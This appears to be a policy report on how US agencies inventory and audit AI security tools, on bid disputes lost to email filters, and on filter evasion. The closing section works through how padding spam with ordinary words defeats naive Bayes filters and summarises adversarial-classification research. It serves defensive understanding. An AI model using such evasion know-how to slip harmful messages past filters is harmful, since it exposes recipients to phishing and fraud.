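An agency must safely stop any high-impact use of AI that does not comply. Switching off an intrusion detector, unlike a chatbot, removes a defence, so the agency could seek a waiver instead. Its chief AI officer may waive a required practice if following it would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

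### One line for Defender, a full entry for Forescout

M-25-21 takes its definition of "AI system" from a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor or map navigation. A spam filter built into an office email package resembles these examples. A malware detector fits the exclusion less well, since its whole purpose is to classify files.

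OMB avoided much of this problem in its 2025 reporting guidance by listing 20 common uses for which an agency can file one consolidated form. The list includes using AI to manage or implement "security controls for information systems" and to prioritise and categorise incoming email. A high-impact use still needs an individual entry, even if it involves an ordinary commercial product.

The form completed by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) shows how little an agency has to disclose. On the line for security controls, OSHRC answered yes, named Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike Falcon, which are both examples given on the form, and reported between 1 and 100 users or licences. It answered no on the line for sorting incoming email, where the examples are tools for organising an inbox. Microsoft sells Defender for both computers and email, so readers cannot tell from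 the form whether AI filters the commission's mail. They also cannot tell whether any of the software acts without human involvement.

| | Consolidated form | Individual entry | Individual entry for a deployed high-impact use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency reports | Whether it uses AI for the task, the product and a range of users | Up to 23 fields, including stage, purpose, output, supplier and security authorization | The same fields, plus nine on risk management |
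| Information on testing | None | A description of any data used to train or evaluate the model | Also whether the agency did testing, an impact assessment and an independent review |
| Field for error rates | No | No | No |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), by contrast, listed its Forescout anomaly detector, a similar tool, individually as high-impact. VA had almost half of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

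The software on OSHRC's form can also act without waiting for a person if the customer sets it up that way. The different treatment is still defensible, because isolating a computer at OSHRC might delay a case about a workplace safety citation, while isolating one at a VA hospital might interrupt care. VA also applies the high-impact label widely. According to the Air Force Times, the label covers the chatbot that helps veterans find information on the department's website.

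The accounts of VA's 2025 inventory do not specify which stage the Forescout tool had reached, so its entry does not prove that the tool is disconnecting anything. MeriTalk reports that of the 367 uses in the inventory, 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and the department had retired 72. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that only 90 of VA's high-impact uses were deployed by April 2026.

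### The deadline of April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. VA had filled in the nine risk management fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It had also moved four others back to development or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The fields mostly record whether a step took place, so a completed entry can show that VA tested a tool but not how the tool performed.

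Other agencies reclassified tools from high-impact to not high-impact, which removed the obligation to assess them. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still under development and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update at the time. Homeland Security revised its list in July.

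The Department of Labor reported only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. CISA has a similar tool for threat reports, but under the earlier rules it had found that none of its uses affected rights or safety. Agencies can evidently classify similar tools differently, so the number of high-impact uses in an inventory depends as much on how the agency reads the rules as on its risks.

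The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026, its inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classifications for such uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact.

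### Authorization to operate

The security rules are older and apply whether or not a system uses AI. Before an agency puts an information system into service, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The agency first rates the damage that a breach or failure would do as low, moderate or high. It then selects matching controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor checks the controls by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing equipment, and the official uses the findings to decide whether to authorize the system.

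An email filter or malware scanner can be relevant to this process in two ways. It is software that could itself have security flaws, and it is also one of the safeguards that protect everything else. Three controls in the catalogue cover the second role:

| Control | What the agency must do | What it says about false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Detect and remove malware where data enters and leaves the system, keep the protection up to date, scan files and respond to detections | The agency must deal with false positives and their possible effect on the system's availability |
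| System monitoring (SI-4) | Watch for attacks, signs of attack and unauthorised connections | The basic control has no such requirement. An optional addition has the agency use profiles of normal traffic to tune its monitors, which NIST says can reduce both false positives and false negatives |
| Spam protection (SI-8) | Detect and act on unsolicited messages, and keep the protection up to date | The basic control has no such requirement. An optional addition calls for filters that learn to recognise legitimate mail better |

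Only the control on malicious code requires agencies to plan for false positives, and it sets no limit on their number. An agency could meet it with a procedure for restoring wrongly removed files. The spam control applies to systems rated moderate or high, and an agency can meet it without counting the legitimate messages its filter holds.

The catalogue also has an optional test of malware protection, in which staff introduce a harmless file that the scanner should recognise and check that it raises an alert. The test confirms that the scanner is running and that the alert reaches someone, but it does not measure how well the scanner tells unfamiliar malware from unfamiliar legitimate software.

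Inspectors general audit each agency's security programme every year under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) is the latest for Veterans Affairs. These audits examine how an agency manages security across all its systems, so they are not designed to measure the accuracy of any single detector.

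The two sets of rules are connected. An individual inventory entry has a field for whether the AI use has an authorization to operate, and OMB has told agencies to update their authorization and monitoring processes for AI. An authorization shows that an official accepted the system's security risk, but it does not show that anyone measured how often the tool is wrong.

### What GAO found at Homeland Security

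The most detailed public audit of AI for cybersecurity at a US agency is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examined DHS. DHS's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity. GAO planned to assess both but dropped the disputed confidence-scoring tool and concluded that DHS had wrongly listed it as AI.

The error exposed a gap in the department's checks. Its technology office had reviewed 79 submissions and removed those that were sensitive or purely for research, but it relied on the department's component agencies to decide whether a tool was AI. Some agencies did not reply when the office asked for revisions. CISA's engineers told GAO that they did not understand how to get a tool taken off the list.

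The audit therefore covered only the remaining tool, which flags personal information, such as names and identity numbers, in the threat reports that companies and agencies submit to CISA. Because this tool protects privacy and does not look for attacks, the audit assessed how CISA manages an AI tool but not any spam filter, malware detector or network monitor.

GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI:

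| Area | Practice | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear goals | Mostly implemented |
| Governance | Roles and responsibilities | Partially implemented |
| Governance | Stakeholder involvement | Fully implemented |
| Governance | Technical specifications | Fully implemented |
| Governance | Compliance with law | Fully implemented |
| Data | Documented sources | Not implemented |
| Data | Reliability | Not implemented |
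| Performance | Documentation of components | Mostly implemented |
| Performance | Documentation of the whole system's tests and results | Minimally implemented |
| Performance | Human supervision | Fully implemented |
| Monitoring | Planning | Partially implemented |

CISA did best on law, consultation and supervision, and worst on the evidence that the tool worked. Officials were not certain what data had been used to develop it. They thought the data might have included invented names and Social Security numbers, but the staff involved had left and CISA kept such records for only three years. CISA gave GAO five test reports. Only one recorded a performance test of the detector itself, which CISA ran after putting the current version into service.

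The audit also describes what amounts to a change of threshold. At first, staff reviewed every submission that might contain personal information. When the volume became too great, CISA changed the rules so that the tool sent a submission to an analyst only if it contained more than one type of personal information. CISA documented that rule changes had reduced false positives. A stricter rule for flagging would be expected to increase misses, but GAO does not report how much personal information got through as a result.

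GAO made eight recommendations, and between September 2024 and January 2025 CISA and DHS did enough for GAO to close them all. CISA now tracks the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time taken to release each report, and analysts monitor these figures monthly. CISA has also written testing procedures.

CISA's response to one recommendation looks less complete. GAO had asked for the sources of the data used to develop the tool. According to GAO's summary, CISA produced a document describing how the tool receives threat reports from outside partners. Those reports are what the tool processes now, but not necessarily what its developers used to build it.

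None of the 11 practices involves testing whether a tool can be evaded, although GAO notes in the audit's introduction that adversaries would be "highly motivated" to exploit cyber defences that use machine learning. The omission matters little for a tool that screens for personal information, but if auditors applied the same practices to a malware detector, it could satisfy all 11 without anyone having tried to evade it.

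### What independent product tests measure

Agencies that lack the staff to test a commercial product can turn to outside laboratories. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria expose antivirus products to current malware and record how much each one stops. Both also run legitimate software to count false alarms. AV-TEST gives separate scores for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability, which includes false alarms. AV-Comparatives can lower a product's award if the product raises too many false alarms.

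Such laboratory results are a better guide than a supplier's advertisement because the laboratory gives every product the same test and counts both kinds of error, but they do not replace local measurement. The laboratory chooses the mix of harmful and harmless files, so an agency cannot work out its own precision from the results. The harmless files are also mostly popular programs. They are less likely to include an agency's old payroll software or a specialist medical application, and a scanner has had less chance to learn that such programs are safe.

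MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, tests security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations. It imitates the methods of a known group of attackers step by step inside a test network and records which steps each product detects or blocks. It does not rank the products. In early rounds, MITRE counted only detections, so a product that raised an alert for almost everything could look excellent. MITRE added tests with harmless activity in 2024.

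These tests cover evasion only in part. Recent malware is often already disguised, and MITRE's scripts include methods that real intruders have used to avoid detection. AV-Comparatives also runs a separate test with a small set of targeted attacks that its staff design to get past defences. A product that does well has handled known evasion methods. But the attacks are largely the same for every product, whereas a determined attacker can study one classifier and repeatedly change a malicious file and test whether it gets through. The standard tests do not measure how long a product would resist such an attacker.

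### Where other governments draw the line

A 2023 California law requires the state to list the high-risk automated decision systems that its agencies use, but its definition of such systems explicitly excludes spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, along with calculators and databases. Under the federal rules, an otherwise excluded security tool is included if it is high-impact. California's exclusion depends on the type of product, so a spam filter stays off the list even if it has blocked hundreds of benefit claims.

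The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted systems on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. These duties include resilience against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. However, the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, and the European Commission gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI. Most security tools are therefore exempt from these duties, although they are the tools attackers have the most reason to evade.

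Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about the government's clients, such as whether to grant a benefit. Departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, and the safeguards increase with the level. A spam filter would normally fall outside the directive because it doesn't make or support these decisions, although an applicant could still lose a benefit if the filter quarantined their application until after the deadline.

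The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre has published non-binding advice for organisations thinking of buying "intelligent security tools". It suggests that they consider whether AI suits their problem, what data the tool will need, and whether they have the skills to run it and interpret its output. A buyer who took the advice seriously would probably learn more about whether a tool suits the job than an agency learns by completing OMB's consolidated form, but nobody outside the organisation would see the answers.

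### How strong is the case for an exemption?

There are reasonable arguments for exempting security tools from a full assessment. OSHRC has at most 100 users of its security software. If it had to write its own impact assessment for Defender, it would repeat work that dozens of larger agencies could do better, and it would take time from the few people who keep its network safe. Most of what a spam filter blocks is spam. Detailed disclosures about thresholds and blind spots would also help attackers.

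An assessment examines a filter and a sample of its decisions, so it can be done even when there are too many decisions for anyone to review each one. The number of messages is therefore a weaker argument against assessment. High volume is a reason to assess a filter, because even the very accurate one in the earlier example blocked 600 legitimate messages a day.

Low stakes are a sound reason to exempt a particular use, but not a whole type of product. The same filter does far more harm when it holds an asylum seeker's evidence than when it holds a newsletter. OMB's rule is better than California's in this respect because it depends on the tool's effect. However, it relies on each agency to consider that effect, and an agency that files the consolidated form does not have to explain why it decided that its filter was not high-impact. In 2024 the law enforcement subcommittee of the National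 AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, recommended narrowing the exception for common commercial products. Wide sales are some evidence that a product works, but not that it is harmless in every office that uses it.

Agencies can justify withholding some details, such as a list of what a detector fails to recognise, which would help an intruder. An overall false positive rate would help much less. OSHRC has already published the names of the products it uses, which are arguably more useful to an attacker than that rate would be. OMB lets agencies leave sensitive details out of their public inventories, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. An agency could publish how many legitimate messages it released from quarantine last year without revealing how its filter works.

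Small agencies would have less work if they did not each have to repeat the same assessments. OMB already tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. CISA or a large agency could test the common products on legitimate government mail and software and against attackers who adapt, then share the results. OSHRC would then need to check only what differs at its own agency, such as how many messages from employers and workers its filter quarantines.

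## What happens when a filter blocks a legitimate message or program?

Most wrongly blocked messages leave no public trace, because neither the sender nor the recipient learns that a filter was involved. Disputes over US government contracts are the best-documented exception. A company whose bid never arrived may have enough money at stake to bring a protest, and the agency must then find out what its mail system did and explain it on the record. Companies can protest to GAO, which audits agencies and also rules on these disputes, or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. The rulings show how much harm one error can do and how hard it is to correct, but they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, since they cover only bidders who discover the loss and pay a lawyer.

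### Blue Glacier and the anti-phishing filter

In October 2015 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, invited bids from small businesses for work in its cybersecurity defence centre. Bids were due by email at 2:00 p.m. on 9 November. According to GAO's *Blue Glacier Management Group, Inc* (2016), Blue Glacier sent its bid at 10:55 a.m., with two attachments that it said were below the size limit. The Treasury's network recorded an email from the company at 1:55 p.m. Both times were before the deadline, and GAO did not explain the three-hour difference. The email never reached the mailbox for bids.

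The contract specialist confirmed receipt of the five bids that arrived on time. She received no quarantine notice, so she had no reason to think there was a sixth. Blue Glacier had asked for confirmation but did not follow up when none came. When the company emailed on 29 January to ask how the competition was going, the specialist didn't recognise its name and didn't reply. The two sides first discussed the missing bid by telephone on 26 February, 109 days after the deadline.

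The specialist asked for the original email to be sent again, and it disappeared again, although two test messages without attachments got through. This time the help desk found it in the filtering system. The attachments had triggered a check for phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or plant malware. Nobody could look up the November email, because the office kept its filter log for only 30 days. The office's deputy chief information officer inferred that the same attachments had triggered the same check the first time. That is likely but not established by GAO's account, which also omits what looked suspicious and whether a learned classifier made the decision.

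GAO denied the protest. It held that a bidder must make sure its bid arrives, and that Blue Glacier's own copy of the email could not prove what the government had received. With the original gone, nobody could rule out that the company had changed its bid after the deadline, though GAO did not suggest that it had. The contracting officer had also decided that admitting another bid in late February would delay the award too much.

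Blue Glacier also argued that the mail system had suffered a "systemic failure". GAO makes an exception for bids lost through such a failure, but it generally requires a breakdown in the agency's procedures that repeatedly loses information. Five other bids had arrived on time and a sixth had arrived late. GAO therefore concluded that the block, if it happened, reflected "the proper functioning of the system to block emails that are suspect". The agency had no duty to search its phishing filter for bids.

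This reasoning establishes that the filter was on and following its settings, but not that it was right to block the bid. Any filter with a false positive rate above zero blocks some legitimate mail while working normally, so a test for breakdowns will miss ordinary misclassification. One blocked bidder out of seven would be a terrible rate if it were typical, but a single competition is too small a sample to tell, and the agency had deleted the log that might have helped. If the agency's inference was correct, the filter also stopped the same bid twice. Resending a wrongly blocked message seldom works, because the filter tends to classify the same contents the same way.

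### Guidehouse and Rick Aviation

The consulting firm Guidehouse lost its chance at a much larger order. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, was buying support for its financial audits. It had rejected Guidehouse's first plan for using small subcontractors and invited a revision by 8:00 a.m. on 21 June. Guidehouse emailed the revised plan at 10:52 p.m. on 20 June, but the message bounced because the attachments were too large. The firm then split the plan between two emails and sent them at 11:03 and 11:06 p.m. Neither arrived, and this time Guidehouse received no failure notice.

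According to GAO's *Guidehouse Inc* (2024), NGA passes incoming mail through a security gateway and then through an appliance that checks for malicious code. Both emails reached the appliance and went no further. NGA's investigator was almost certain that the appliance had dropped them, but could not confirm whether it had dropped, blocked or quarantined them. The public version of the decision omits the gateway's label for the emails, so outsiders cannot tell what triggered the block. Without the new plan, the failing grade stood, and NGA gave the $71 million order to another firm. Guidehouse learned of the problem only from NGA's explanation of the award. GAO denied its protest too.

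NGA confirmed receipt of Guidehouse's other documents on 22 June, the day after the deadline. According to GAO's decision, the agency complained that Guidehouse never followed up on the one missing confirmation. But by the time the firm could have noticed it was missing, a new copy of the document would have been late.

The third case, *Rick Aviation, Inc. v. United States* (Smith, 2026), is a Court of Federal Claims decision about a competition to supply 32 million gallons of jet fuel at an airport in Virginia. Rick Aviation emailed its offer to the Defense Logistics Agency at 1:27 p.m. on 22 May 2025, almost a full day before the deadline. A minute later it received an automated notice that the message had been delivered. But the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which screens the logistics agency's mail, had quarantined the offer and told neither the company nor the contracting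 officer.

The sender check from the invoice example triggered the quarantine, here using a standard called the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). DISA found that Rick Aviation's published list of permitted servers did not include the one that had sent the offer. The check applied a fixed rule, and on DISA's account its result was correct, so the case provides no evidence about the accuracy of spam or phishing classifiers. It does show the harm done by quarantining a message without telling anyone, which would be the same if a classifier had made the decision.

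The delivery notice probably showed less than it seemed to. "Delivered" commonly means that the next server accepted the message, and that server may still hold or discard it. Rick Aviation said the government had sent the notice, the government said the company's own server had sent it, and Smith found no proof of where it came from. Smith wrote that, at best, it showed the offer had reached DISA.

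In August, the logistics agency awarded the contract to Avfuel, whose $96.4 million offer was the only one for that airport in the inbox. Rick Aviation gave notice of a protest in September. DISA then found Rick Aviation's offer, so this time the agency had evidence beyond the bidder's own copy. Rick Aviation still lost, because of the wording of the rule on late bids.

### The late-bid rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, makes bidders responsible for getting their offers to the office named in the invitation by the deadline. Lawyers call the rule "late is late". It prevents a company from using news or market prices that its rivals did not have, and it spares officials from judging excuses. The contracting officer may consider a late offer only if it arrives before the award and accepting it would not unduly delay the purchase. The offer must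 also fit one of three exceptions:

- *Electronic commerce.* The offer came by an authorised electronic method and reached the first point of entry to the government's systems by 5:00 p.m. on the working day before the deadline.
- *Government control.* Acceptable evidence shows that the offer was at the government installation designated for receipt, and under the government's control, before the deadline.
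- *Only offer.* The agency asked for proposals and received no other.

The first exception dates from a time when some electronic systems processed messages in overnight batches. When the government set a single standard for late offers in 1999, officials expected fewer than 1% of offers to be late. They wrote in the Federal Register (1999) that the government would consider offers that its own mishandling had made late. They gave no sign of having considered that a filter might misclassify an offer and hold it.

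GAO and several judges disagree about whether the government control exception covers email. GAO has held since 2002 that it does not. If it did, GAO reasons, an email that missed the first exception's 5:00 p.m. cut-off could still be accepted under the government control exception, and the first exception would serve no purpose. GAO applied this reading in 2022, after a Food and Drug Administration server quarantined an on-time proposal from VERSA Integrated Solutions. Jenner & Block's *Government Contracts Legal Round-Up* (2022) summarises that case. GAO applied the same reading again in Guidehouse, after doubting whether the exceptions were part of that competition's rules.

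One judge of the Court of Federal Claims agreed with GAO in 2004, but later judges mostly have not. Wolski (2016), in *Federal Acquisition Services Team, LLC v. The United States*, applied the exception to the company's bid, which had reached a DISA server four and a half hours before the deadline. DISA screened the email for viruses and spam and passed it to the Special Operations Command, whose server rejected it as too large. The invitation had set a limit of 20 megabytes. The company's files totaled just under 18 megabytes, but the email was almost 25 on arrival because email systems encode attachments in a bulkier form.

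FAST had already lost at GAO, which found no systemic failure because only two other bidders were known to have had trouble and both had managed to resend. The court obtained a fuller record, which showed that at least seven bidders had reported problems and that the contracting officer had exchanged emails with one of them over a morning before telling GAO that she knew of no others. The agency had also accepted a proposal that never reached the designated mailbox. A finding that a fault was isolated is reliable only if someone has searched thoroughly for other cases, and in Blue Glacier there was no log to search.

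Schwartz (2022), in *eSimplicity, Inc. v. USA*, gave the most careful answer to GAO's reading. He pointed out that the first exception requires only that an offer reach the point of entry, while the second requires both receipt at a particular installation and government control. Some emails could therefore meet the first and not the second, so neither exception is redundant. Nothing in the text of the second limits it to paper. Schwartz also criticized the earlier decisions on his own side, including FAST, for reaching the right result with thin reasoning.

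The eSimplicity bid, for technical support to the Navy, had also exceeded a size limit, but the Navy had never published the limit and its servers sent no failure notice. Schwartz held that the Navy had rejected the bid under an undisclosed criterion and told it to reconsider. The Navy instead cancelled the competition and ran a new one, which eSimplicity won. The government appealed anyway, hoping for a ruling that would bind both GAO and the court. The appeals court dismissed the case in December 2024 because the original competition no longer existed (Castellano and Kramarczyk, 2025, *Postscript VIII*). One of its judges had said he was "baffled" that officials had not simply amended the rule in twenty years.

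| Bidder | What stopped the email | Did the bidder get a failure notice? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Glacier | Apparently an anti-phishing check on the attachments | No | Lost at GAO |
| Guidehouse | Almost certainly a malware scanner, for reasons not made public | Not for the two lost emails | Lost at GAO |
| Rick Aviation | A fixed check on the sending server | No, and it received a delivery notice | Lost in court |
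| FAST | A published size limit | Yes, within minutes | Lost at GAO, won in court |
| eSimplicity | An unpublished size limit | No | Won in court |

The two winners' emails had run into size limits. The three bidders whose emails were stopped by a security check all lost, and Rick Aviation lost in the forum that had been friendlier to bidders. Smith did not adopt GAO's view that the government control exception excludes email. He held that no exception applies unless the offer reached the inbox named in the invitation before the award. DISA's quarantine did not count as that inbox. FAST had met this requirement because the award was on hold during its protest and the court's order to accept the bid counted as timely receipt.

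A bidder's rights may now depend on when it learns that its email was quarantined. If it learns before the award, someone can release the email and the exceptions may apply. If the filter sends no notice, the bidder will probably learn of the problem too late, when it hears who won.

Rick Aviation also relied on eSimplicity, arguing that the government had never announced a requirement for a correct SPF record. Smith answered that such a record is not a basis for comparing offers. File size isn't either, so his answer does little to distinguish the two cases. A better distinction is that SPF is a public standard and a company can check its own record, whereas no bidder could have looked up the Navy's file size limit.

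### What the rewrite of the rules has changed

The government is rewriting the whole FAR but has not yet resolved the main disagreement. David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, wrote in July 2026 that interim text gives contracting officers more discretion over late offers for commercial products and services. The interim text leaves the government control exception unchanged for all other purchases. The Rick Aviation competition used the older text.

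Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026, with a month for comments and no date for final rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The list in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) omits the parts on commercial purchases, sealed bids and negotiated contracts, which deal with late offers. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the government, called the June proposals a first instalment, so the rules on late offers could still change.

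The Department of Veterans Affairs already has a more flexible rule for some of its purchases. Under *852.273-70 Late offers* (2021), a contracting officer may consider a late offer if that is in the government's best interest, except in sealed bidding. Under such a rule, an officer who found a quarantined bid the day after a deadline could accept it without first working out which server counts as an installation. The rule would not have required anyone to accept Blue Glacier's bid in February, when the evaluation was nearly over.

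### Who should bear the loss?

Sometimes only the sender knows that a blocked message exists. A telephone call takes a bidder a few minutes, and the government conceded in court that Rick Aviation's offer might have been timely if the company had called. Smith thought it unreasonable to expect the contracting officer to ask DISA about an offer she didn't know was coming. He quoted evidence from an earlier case that DISA drops over 85% of inbound email because of the sender's reputation, so searching everything it blocks would be a large task. Rick Aviation was also responsible for its own SPF record, and reopening an award months later is unfair to the winner, which followed the rules.

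One argument for putting the burden on agencies is that they choose the filter, its threshold, whether it sends notices and how long it keeps records. Senders control none of these and usually can't see them. Even a careful sender depends on an official to answer. Blue Glacier's inquiry in January got no reply, and FAST asked several times for confirmation before the contracting officer replied, two days after the deadline, that its proposal had not arrived. GAO held the deletion of the log against Blue Glacier, although the agency had set the 30-day limit. *Late is Late Update* (2024), by Fox Rothschild, a law firm that represents contractors, argues that an agency must consider a bid sent on time if a government server delays or refuses it, because the fault is outside the bidder's control.

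The present rule also gives an agency less reason to fix its filter. The best threshold depends on the loss from each false positive, and an agency can overlook that loss if it falls on bidders. The government loses a competing offer too. It bought $96 million of jet fuel after considering one offer for that airport while a second was in quarantine. Nobody has disclosed Rick Aviation's price, so the cost to the taxpayer is unknown and may be zero.

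In 2017, a Florida appeals court placed responsibility for a lost email on the owner of the spam filter that deleted it. A court clerk had emailed an order to the law firm representing the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority, a public water utility. The firm's system deleted the email as spam without any notification, and the utility missed its deadline to appeal. The judges refused to excuse the missed deadline, noting that the firm had rejected a consultant's advice to use a safer arrangement because it didn't want to pay for it.

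I would divide the burden by who can act.

A bidder can check its SPF record and call the agency before the deadline, but afterward only the agency can search its quarantine. It is therefore fair to expect the agency to search then, and to give the bidder the benefit of the doubt if the agency has destroyed the evidence.

### Errors outside procurement

A supplier's mistake can affect many organisations at once. In late April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft said this happened because the messages resembled those used in spam attacks, and it fixed the problem by reverting to an earlier version of the model. Recipients could still find the messages in their junk folders.

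In the same week, Microsoft's security software wrongly flagged links to documents on Adobe's cloud service. The false alarm led some users to submit the links to ANY.RUN, a public malware analysis service, to check whether they were dangerous. ANY.RUN reported that this had exposed more than a thousand documents, many of them confidential, and made the submissions private.

In February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing after Microsoft changed its criteria for suspicious web addresses. Microsoft had to unblock the addresses and release the held mail. Because a detection rule caused the incident, it illustrates the risks of central updates more than those of learned models.

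Blocking a legitimate program can do more immediate damage than blocking a message, because a computer may need the program to run. On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The National Science Foundation's headquarters lost computer access, Kentucky's state police told officers to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but technicians often had to repair machines one at a time, since a computer without a network connection can't download a correction.

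Webroot, another antivirus supplier, made a similar mistake in April 2017. Its faulty rule was live for 13 minutes, and customers spent days restoring the Windows files and business programs that it had quarantined. A faulty rule can therefore disrupt customers long after the supplier withdraws it. Agencies can limit the damage by testing each update on a small group of computers first, although this delays protection against new malware on the rest.

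Filters that look for offensive words are a particular problem for legislatures, which sometimes need those words to discuss a bill. In 2003 a new filter at the UK House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was then considering.

### What limits the harm

A failure notice lets the sender act while there is still time. In the FAST competition, several bidders whose emails bounced sent smaller ones before the deadline. The safest way to give notice is for the receiving server to reject a message while the sending server is still connected. The sending server then notifies its own user. If the receiving server accepts the message first and sends a notice to the apparent sender later, the notice may go to an innocent person whose address a criminal has forged. Attackers can also learn from a rejection that their message failed, but the server need not give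 the reason.

The recipient needs a notice too. A mailbox for bids has a known address and deadline, so the agency could search the quarantine for messages to that address after the deadline passes and before it evaluates the bids. This would be more practical than a daily list of everything the filter had stopped, which few officials would read. Security staff could open any plausible bids in a sandbox and release those that are harmless. Such a search would probably have found Blue Glacier's bid, and DISA did find Rick Aviation's once someone asked. It would not have helped Guidehouse if NGA's appliance deleted the emails, which is a reason to quarantine doubtful messages instead of deleting them.

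Agencies need to keep filter logs until the people affected have a reason to ask about a missing message. Blue Glacier raised its missing bid after 109 days, Guidehouse protested 128 days after sending its emails, and Rick Aviation gave notice after 124 days. In all three cases, an agency that kept logs for only 30 days would already have deleted the relevant entries. For bids, a sensible minimum is the time until the award plus the period for protests. If the log also recorded a fingerprint of each attachment, the agency could compare it with the bidder's copy to check whether the bidder had changed the file. That would address GAO's main concern about Blue Glacier without requiring the agency to store every suspicious file.

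A second way to reach the agency helps when a filter blocks a message without the sender's knowledge. Timm advises bidders to send their offers before 5:00 p.m. at least one working day early, telephone the contracting officer at once, and have another method of delivery ready if the invitation allows one. Fox Rothschild warns them not to treat an automated delivery response as proof of receipt. An agency can help by accepting uploads to a website that issues a receipt only after the file reaches the office that will read it. It would also need to answer the telephone before the deadline, and to offer the same alternatives to people who send an appeal or a benefit claim and have no lawyer to warn them about filters.

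## How do spam and phishing get past filters?

Filters also deliver mail they should have stopped. Some of these errors happen by chance, but people who send phishing or spam (unsolicited bulk email, mostly advertising) also design their messages to get past filters. Naive Bayes, the simple classifier from the invoice example, shows why this can be easy.

### Why harmless words help a harmful message

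The invoice example multiplied one ratio for each feature. Programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same result. The weight of a word *w* is its log-odds:

weight(*w*) = ln [*P*(*w* | spam) ÷ *P*(*w* | legitimate)]

Here *P*(*w* | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *P*(*w* | legitimate) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds the weights of all the words in a message to the logarithm of the starting odds and treats the message as spam if the total is above the threshold.

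Suppose the starting odds that a message is spam are even, so their logarithm is 0, and the message contains three words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each word adds about 3.0 to the logarithm, for a total of 9.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1, that the message is spam. The sender then adds ten ordinary words, each three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each subtracts about 1.1, so the total falls to −2.0. The odds are now 8,000 ÷ 3¹⁰, or 0.135 to 1, a probability of about 12%. Six ordinary words would have been enough to get the message past a filter that blocks anything with a spam probability above 95%.

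A sender can make spam or phishing look more legitimate to a naive Bayes filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter counts each added word as independent evidence that the message is legitimate, and adding them takes almost no effort. The message still contains the advertisement or fraudulent link, and the recipient can ignore the extra words.

### A game between spammer and filter

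Spammers were already padding their messages when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game. In their experiments, the spammer earned 20 points for each spam message that got through and paid one point for each word added or replaced, so changing up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The filter gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for each spam message it delivered, and lost at least ten for each legitimate message it blocked. The researchers used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. These are the results with the ten-point penalty:

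| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Replaced words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

When a message looks harmless, the adversary-aware filter identifies which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This restored all the accuracy lost when spammers disguised their messages by adding words.

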